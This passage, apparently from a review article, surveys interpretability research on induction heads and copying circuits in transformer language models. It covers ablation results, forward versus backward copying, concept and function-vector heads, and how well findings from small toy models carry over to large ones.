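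The last two columns show how much accuracy on those simpler tasks fell, relative to the intact model, when Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. The models trained only on text depended on these heads more. In the two smaller sizes, training on copy sequences produced induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them, but the extra heads seem to have been redundant. The ablation results are noisy; removing random heads from the smallest text-only model raised its accuracy by 17%. Perplexity may also have risen partly because the copy sequences displaced natural text.

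As a further control, Sabry and Belz trained models on backward copying. The models' scores for backward-copying heads stayed near zero, so training on a copy task doesn't guarantee that the expected heads will form.

### Which results concern copying itself?

The results for IDENTITY, string copying with substring lookup, and inserted copy sequences concern copying itself. They support transfer to other tasks that require a lookup, but the evidence for broader transfer is weak. SET is less certain because removing duplicates may teach the model something that copying alone doesn't. The results for brackets and cellular automata concern structured data in general, as do most of the gains on language and code.

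Even for retrieval, nobody has shown that the benefit comes from the induction circuit. A good test would compare two copying models with the same architecture and similar accuracy. One would train on blocks of constant length and copy by position, and the other would train on blocks of varying length and copy by matching. If only the matching model's attention layers helped with retrieval, the benefit would very likely come from the matching mechanism. If both models' layers helped equally, the benefit would have to come from something they share, such as heads that pass on a token's identity.

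## Do findings from small copying models hold in large language models?

Findings from small copying models hold fairly well in large language models for exact copying, but less well for other abilities. Separate evidence is needed on whether large models contain heads that pass the repeated-sequence test, whether the models use those heads to copy, and whether the heads explain anything besides copying.

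### Finding the heads and removing them

There is strong evidence that large models contain induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open language models, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found similar induction scores in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads can also work on speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model of both speech and text, half of the 50 best-matching heads for text were also among the 50 best for speech.

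Counts of induction heads are less reliable because they depend on the definition. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens and saw the number of induction heads rise from 4 to 39. Their definition includes any head whose attention, among the 21 positions within ten tokens of the match, is highest on the token right after the match. About one in 21 of the model's 144 heads, or roughly seven, would meet this definition by chance, so an untrained model can appear to have induction heads when it should have none.

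Removing induction heads damages copying in large models too. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures how often a model recalling a list moves on to the next item. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability fell from 0.98 to 0.28 when the top 50 induction heads were removed, but only to 0.90 when 50 random heads were removed. Removing one induction head made almost no difference, and a clear gap appeared only when about ten were removed.

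Copying can depend on MLPs as well as attention heads. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Zeroing the MLP removes everything it contributes to later layers, so the larger drop doesn't mean that the MLP itself copies. Still, researchers cannot find such a dependence in attention-only models, which have no MLPs.

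### Copying forward and backward

*Born a Transformer* tests whether the theory of length generalization applies to pretrained models. In its retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and then a query token, and must output the token to the left or right of an earlier occurrence of the query. These are the answers for the string `a f c f b d`:

| Query | Which occurrence | Answer to the left | Answer to the right | Does a C-RASP program exist? |
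|---|---|---|---|---|
| `b` | The only one | `f` | `d` | Yes |
| `f` | The first | `a` | `c` | Yes |
| `f` | The last | `c` | `b` | No |

Tasks with a C-RASP program should generalize to longer strings. A head can check whether a token has appeared before, which is enough to identify its first occurrence. It can't attend to later tokens, so it can't identify the last occurrence in the same way. The paper proves that no other C-RASP program solves the problem.

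In theory, the direction of copying makes no difference, because an induction circuit needs only a small change to copy backward. The previous-token head still records `a` at the position of the first `f`. A later head, called an anti-induction head, then attends to that `f` and copies the recorded `a` through V-composition.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. The strings had 10 to 50 letters and digits, and the prompts included solved examples. Every model was better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and better at copying forward than backward. These gaps remained when the prompt contained only examples, so words such as "right" or "forward" did not cause them.

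The theory also did not predict which tasks the pretrained models would do well on. They copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, although no C-RASP program exists for that task, and did poorly at retrieving the token next to a first occurrence, although a C-RASP program does exist for it. The theory is about what a model learns when it is trained on a task, and prompting a model may not reveal everything it could learn.

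Fifty tokens may also be too few for ambiguous matches to cause errors. The researchers tested longer copies with paragraphs of randomized Lorem Ipsum, a Latin-like filler text, each about 500 tokens long. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different places. Nearly all errors began at ambiguous tokens, as the theory of copying by matching predicts, though this would be weaker evidence if most tokens in the paragraphs were ambiguous. The same models made no errors when copying passages from recent scientific papers.

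The difference between directions also appeared in a practical task. The Llama models received a list of software changes, ordered from newest to oldest, and repeated it almost perfectly in the same order but less accurately in reverse.

Ablations explain the difference. Removing induction heads severely damaged forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, while removing anti-induction heads did the opposite. The anti-induction heads were weaker in the pretrained models. Models probably get much more practice from ordinary text in predicting what follows a repeated word than in recalling what came before it.

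The researchers then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between directions that pretraining had produced, and training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. As the theory predicted, the model reached perfect accuracy on the longer inputs for every task with a C-RASP program, while its accuracy dropped on every task without one. The researchers counted only runs whose training loss fell to zero, and they fine-tuned only this model, so larger models might behave differently.

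### Copying tokens and copying words

Language models often split a word into several tokens, such as `w`, `ax` and `wing` for "waxwing". An induction head can copy these one at a time, but this doesn't help with translation, where the translated word has different tokens and often a different number of them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have a second set of heads, concept induction heads, that copy a word's meaning.

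To find them, the researchers looked for heads that affect more than the next token. Suppose a prompt contains random tokens, "waxwing", the same random tokens again, and then `w`. The researchers took a head's output at the token just before the second `w` and inserted it into a prompt with a different first half. If this raised the probability of `ax` after `w`, the head carried information about the token after next. A head's concept copying score is its average effect over 1,024 names and other multi-token phrases. Its token copying score measures its effect on the next token in random sequences.

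In four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked high for both token copying and concept copying. In a control that measured the effect on the second of several random tokens, the largest effects were at most a third as large as for real phrases, so concept heads weren't simply copying several tokens at once. The two types of head also attended to different tokens. Before copying "windowpane" (`window`, `p`, `ane`), token heads attended to `window` and concept heads to `ane`, where the model has the whole word available. A standard induction test on random tokens would therefore miss many concept heads.

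In the ablations, the prompt listed ten words and then the same words in another form, such as translations or synonyms. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Heads removed | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Fails | Little change | Little change |
| Concept induction heads | Little change | Little change | Large drop |

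General damage to the model can't explain this pattern, because each removal had little effect on the task that the other ruined. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because both types of head can copy them. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may be able to help with meaning.

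Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would normally have copied exactly. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote an equivalent one-line version.

The translation test shows that the concept heads carry a word's meaning without its language. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B one prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and another that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they inserted the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the model's run on the second, the model tended to write "child" in Chinese.

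Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates, had the opposite effect. When given these heads' outputs from a French-English prompt, a model translating from German to Russian still translated the same word, but into English. Concept heads and function-vector heads overlap somewhat, since the top concept head in both Llama models was also the top function-vector head.

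### Learning a task from examples

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two abilities that depend on different attention heads. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token in a text than the 50th. Most other work measures few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model solves a new problem after seeing a few solved ones in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads on both measures. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with ten solved examples of one task. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the head's average output. A head's function-vector score is how much inserting this average raises the probability of the correct answer.

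In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry task information. Song and colleagues' language-model ablations may have this problem, because they compared induction heads only with random ones.

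To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and kept the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally, so studies of small models could easily have overestimated the role of induction in larger ones.

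This is good evidence that large models can learn from examples without most of their pure induction heads. Matching may still help them do so, because heads that do both jobs remained in the model.

The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much prediction improves from the 50th to the 500th token. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three newer models. The damage from removing induction heads grew with position in the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads soon leveled off. This makes sense if induction heads are more useful when there is more text to copy from.

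Function-vector heads may still develop with the help of induction. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many heads with high function-vector scores at the end of training had high induction scores earlier, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions and only look less like induction heads as their attention spreads out. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could block induction during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

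Feucht and colleagues offer a reason for the weak effect of induction heads on few-shot accuracy: few of the tasks require exact copying.

### The same heads in two language tasks

A head that a large model reuses in another task may do something different there. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In indirect object identification, the model gets a text in which Matthew and Robert were at school and Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to output "Matthew". In the Colored Objects task, it gets a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to output the color of one of them.

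In both tasks, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that a word has appeared before, and mover heads copy the answer. Between these steps, the names task uses inhibition heads to reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name, so they copy the other name. The colors task instead uses content-gatherer heads to pass on which object the question is about. Of the 32 heads that mattered most across the tasks, 25 (78%) were the same. That share depends on the cutoff for counting a head as important, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

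GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colors in the question but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colors. Another head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. When the researchers forced that head and three of the inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The mover heads, which the researchers had not edited, attended less to the wrong colors, as the analysis of the name task had predicted. This is better evidence for a shared circuit than the increase alone, which is not surprising because the researchers gave the model information about which answers were wrong.

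The induction heads in both circuits mainly signal that a word has occurred before, and other heads copy the answer. An induction head therefore does not always predict the token it attends to.

### A separate output for copying

*Copy-Paste Language Models* changes the architecture instead of removing heads. It adds an output that assigns probabilities $\alpha(\tau)$ to the earlier positions $\tau$. The probability that this output gives to a token $v$ is the total for all positions where $v$ occurs. The model mixes it with the ordinary prediction:

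$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau).$$

The model sets $\lambda$ at every position. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, and `B` has a probability of 90% in the copying output and 5% in the ordinary output, its final probability is 73%.

The earlier counts of 4 induction heads with this output and 13 to 15 without it come from models with 1.7 billion parameters. They cover heads that had an induction score above 0.3 on a random block written twice, 128 tokens in total. With full attention, the new model predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model had a loss of 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 from guessing evenly among all tokens.

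So a transformer doesn't need a dozen induction heads to copy well. But the copying output does much the same job as an induction head. To choose the token after a match, it needs keys that contain information about the preceding token or its position. The count of 4 doesn't include this output, so the result doesn't show that these models do any less matching.

The ordinary output layer may explain why other models form so many induction heads. During training, this layer compresses the error signal from one value per vocabulary token into a much shorter vector, and in a model with 135 million parameters the signal lost over 99% of its size there. The copying output covers only the positions in the context, and early in a text it preserved up to 85% of the signal's size. If the signal is too weak for a single head to learn reliable copying, a model may end up with many heads that each contribute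 a little.

Three other experiments fit this explanation:

- When a sequence repeated one symbol from a vocabulary of about 512,000, an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy, while one with the copying output solved the task.
- Blocking the error signal from the copying output to the rest of the model removed most of the benefit.
- Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257, gained nothing from the copying output.

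These experiments measured how well the models learn but did not count their induction heads. Counting the heads in byte-level models would test the explanation more directly. If it is right, ordinary byte-level models should need fewer induction heads, and so should small copying models, which often have no more tokens in their vocabularies than dimensions in their vectors.

### Does narrow training make circuits too simple?

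A model trained on a single task may find a solution that a language model would not use. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives an example, using a symbolic version of the task with Matthew and Robert. After `A B B` and an end marker, the answer is `A`, and after `A B A` it is `B`. With six names there are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them.

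A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it was always right. One head raised the logits of both names, and the other mostly raised the correct name and lowered the wrong one:

$$(\text{correct} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{correct} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{correct}.$$

GPT-2 uses several types of heads in several layers for the natural-language version of the task. Adhikari argues that training on many tasks may make circuits in large models more complex than any one task requires.

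The fixed order of the names accounts for part of this simplicity. A model can add the names in the first two positions and subtract the name in the third, which for `A B B` leaves `A` without comparing any names. The trained model's second head doesn't follow this method exactly, but it can't compare names either. Its query at the end marker is the same in every sequence, so the ratio of its attention to the first two names can't depend on which one appears again. In real sentences, names can appear in many places and a model has to detect the repetition, so the comparison with GPT-2 is partly between two different tasks.

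The architecture also affects the result. A model with two layers of one head each solved the same task mainly through Q- and V-composition. Because every possible sequence was in the training data, accuracy alone can't show whether a model learned a general rule or memorized the 60 answers.

One reply to the objection is that a toy model only has to supply a hypothesis, which researchers can then test in a large model. Merullo and colleagues make a similar argument. They used earlier work on names in GPT-2 small to predict how a larger model would respond to changes in a different task.

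Small copying models have given researchers good hypotheses about exact copying. Researchers used them to find the right heads in Llama and correctly predicted that copying errors would start at ambiguous tokens. Their prediction that direction makes no difference was wrong for pretrained models, but they used the same theory to look for anti-induction heads, which explained the failure.

Small copying models have been less useful for predicting what large models learn besides copying. Concept heads would not help a model trained on random letters, because the letters have no meaning, and neither would function-vector heads, because the task never changes. To study abilities that depend on meaning or on recognizing a task, researchers have to start from the large model or design a toy task that requires those abilities.

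Adhikari did not test the two-head circuit in a pretrained model, but part of it may exist in one. Merullo and colleagues studied the name task in GPT-2 Medium and found that the most important head for the final choice attended to the repeated name and lowered its logit. This resembles the subtraction in the toy model, except that in GPT-2 Medium other heads determine which name to subtract.
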